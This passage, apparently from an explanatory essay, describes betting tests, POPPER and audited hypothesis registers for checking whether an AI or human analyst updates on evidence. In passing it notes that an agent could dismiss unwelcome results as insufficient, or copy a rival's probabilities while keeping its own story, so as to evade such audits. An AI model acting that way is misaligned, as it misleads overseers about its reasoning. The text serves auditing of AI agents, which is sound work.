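Suppose the rival assigns a probability of 0.8 to each month repeating the last, and bets against the analyst, whose forecast is always 50%. If the 0.8 is correct, the stake grows on average by the same 0.19 nats a month as before, so a twentyfold gain takes about 16 months. With 13 repeats and 3 changes in those months, a $1 stake becomes $28.80. If the months were independent and split evenly into 8 repeats and 8 changes, it would shrink to 3 cents.

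If the analyst had reserved some probability for the rival, Bayes' rule would multiply the rival's odds by the same factor. But the bet doesn't require this, so an analyst with a prior of 1 loses the money just as fast, and the company can see the losses.

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might deserve attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. The bettor must declare each bet before the outcome but doesn't need a complete plan. Someone who doubts a weather forecaster can bet on rain one day and temperature the next, depending on what the forecaster predicts. The rival could therefore notice the runs after a year and start betting on them, although it would win nothing for the earlier months. A winning bet also offers a replacement for the framework, which a predictive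 check does not. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) explains that the choice of bets implies an alternative hypothesis that one can plausibly adopt after rejecting the original.

The company has to count the stakes of every rival it tries. If 20 rivals start with $1 each, and one reaches $20 while the rest lose everything, the company still has only the $20 it started with and has learned nothing. Longer-range forecasts can also overlap. If the analyst forecasts restrictions over the next six months, it makes new forecasts before the old ones are settled. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that simply multiplying the results is then no longer valid if the company checks them continually, and describes corrections.

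The company can also reverse the bet by having the framework bet against a constant forecast of the base rate. In the opening example, with restrictions in 20 of 100 months, the base-rate analyst would stay at $1 because its economic explanations never change its forecast. The measured analyst, which forecast 60% in months with an import surge and 10% in others, would reach $20 in about 28 months on average. The overconfident analyst would have 11 cents left after 100 months, although its Brier score was better than the base rate's. Because the stakes multiply, near-certain forecasts that prove wrong cause large losses, so this result reflects the analyst's 95% and 5% forecasts more than the theory behind them.

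POPPER combines its tests in the same way, treating each as a bet against the claim that there is no effect. For the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, the first test found nothing and halved the stake. The second raised it to 2.7, and by the fourth it was 30.8, well above the 10 that the researchers required to keep the false-alarm rate to at most 10%. In three sets of shuffled data, POPPER's actual rates were between 8% and 10%, compared with 17% to 31% when the researchers combined the results by an older method. POPPER supported 58% to 64% of the hypotheses that it should have.

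The guarantee depends on competent tests. When Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the false-alarm rate for interleukin-2 rose to 78%. POPPER also never refutes a hypothesis, and one that loses its bets remains unsupported. A company that wants to catch a framework overriding the evidence therefore also needs a rival to bet against it, which is still a proposal for language models.

A bet can't test an explanation that makes no difference to the forecasts. A rival can also win just by being less wrong, and an analyst could avoid losing by copying the rival's probabilities while still explaining every month's outcome by economic interest.

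### A record of hypotheses and revisions

Several of these tests work only if somebody keeps a record of the analyst's earlier statements. A full record lists each hypothesis with its probability, its predictions, the date the analyst proposed it, all the evidence for and against it, and every revision. For the trade analyst, it would show that he or she replaced the steelmakers with the carmakers, and then the carmakers with the grain exporters, each time after a failed forecast. An outsider could then calculate how much three such failures should have changed the analyst's confidence in the core theory.

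*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* describes a working version, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An AI agent must record every hypothesis, with a probability and a predicted observation, in a register it can add to but not rewrite. The agent can change the probability only when it attaches evidence. It may declare a hypothesis supported only if the probability is at least 80%, and refuted only if it is 20% or lower. It must shelve the rest and give a reason.

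The researchers gave GPT-5.5 three problems about which crystal structures a simulation favours and why. An agent that only planned its work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicit changes of belief. With the register, the agent lowered its probability for a plausible textbook explanation of how atoms arrange themselves in one family of crystals from 50% to 14% in response to evidence, and raised its probability for another explanation from 45% to 83%. The comparison rests on three runs of each kind, and the register required the agent to update its beliefs, so the result is stronger evidence of better record-keeping than of better reasoning.

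Every hypothesis that started above 70% ended as supported. The researchers say the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested the ones it favoured hard enough. The register doesn't show which explanation is right, because the agent itself chooses the tests, states the new probabilities, and decides whether a computed result is trustworthy. If it marks a result as insufficient, its belief doesn't change, so an agent with a fixed framework could dismiss all unwelcome evidence this way. But the dismissals would stay in the record, and an outsider could check whether the agent rejected unwelcome results more often than welcome ones.

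*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an AI agent use its record of hypotheses and results as it works. After each experiment, the system checks every hypothesis so far against all the results and labels each result as supporting it, conflicting with it or neutral. It then updates the probabilities, picks the next hypothesis from four candidates, and shows the agent the whole record before accepting a final answer. Yu, Feng and colleagues compared the system with a plain agent on 243 attempts to discover altered laws of physics, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

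| Error | Plain agent | With the audited record |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed something its data did not support | 25.1% | 19.8% |
| Explored too narrow a range of hypotheses | 16.9% | 14.8% |
| Kept a belief after recognising contrary evidence | 15.7% | 9.5% |

The last row is a fall from about 38 runs to 23. Narrow exploration fell only from about 41 to 36, which could easily be chance. A record helps an agent act on conflicts it has noticed, but apparently does much less to help it think of a theory outside its usual range. The share of laws that the agent got right rose from 47% to 61%. When the researchers removed the system's parts one after another, the belief updates accounted for 3 points of that gain and the choice among several candidates for 7. On enzyme-reaction problems, the belief updates accounted for 11 of 15 points.

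Yu and colleagues also tried an adapted version of POPPER, which tested the agent's current hypothesis before the agent submitted an answer. On the enzyme problems, this raised accuracy from 64% to 75% with one model but lowered it from 88% to 70% with another. Evidently, an agent can respond badly to a failed test as well as ignore one.

A record contains only what the agent writes down. If the trade analyst registers sixteen economic hypotheses and no others, the company can notice the gap only if it already suspects that something other than economics might matter.

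### Which tests to combine

The table sets the tests against five failures.

| Test | Explanations that fit any outcome | Prior of 1 | New excuse after each failure | True theory left out | Drift towards its own view | Tried on AI systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions before the evidence | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | In part, by POPPER and the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol |
| Asking about both outcomes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes, but on forecasts of events |
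| Martingale Score | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive checks | No | No | No | Yes, with the right feature | No | Proposal |
| Running bet | Only if the framework must bet too | No | No | Yes, with a better rival | No | Proposal, though POPPER bets against "no effect" |
| Record of hypotheses | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

Predictive checks and bets get a "No" for detecting a prior of 1 because they can show that a framework forecasts badly, but not that its holder will never give it up.

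Recording predictions before the evidence arrives, asking about both outcomes and keeping a running bet together cover all five failures, at least in part. All three fit into one monthly routine. Before the month begins, the company records the analyst's probabilities, asks separate copies how each outcome would change their confidence, and lets the rival place its bet. Keeping the answers permanently takes little extra work, and after a year or two the record would show whether the analyst's confidence had ever fallen. When a statistic settles the question, an evidence flip can also show whether the analyst is using the data at all.

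The rival explanation matters most because it is the only part of the routine that can bring in a theory the analyst has left out. It should come from someone who takes border clashes seriously, not from a second economic analyst.
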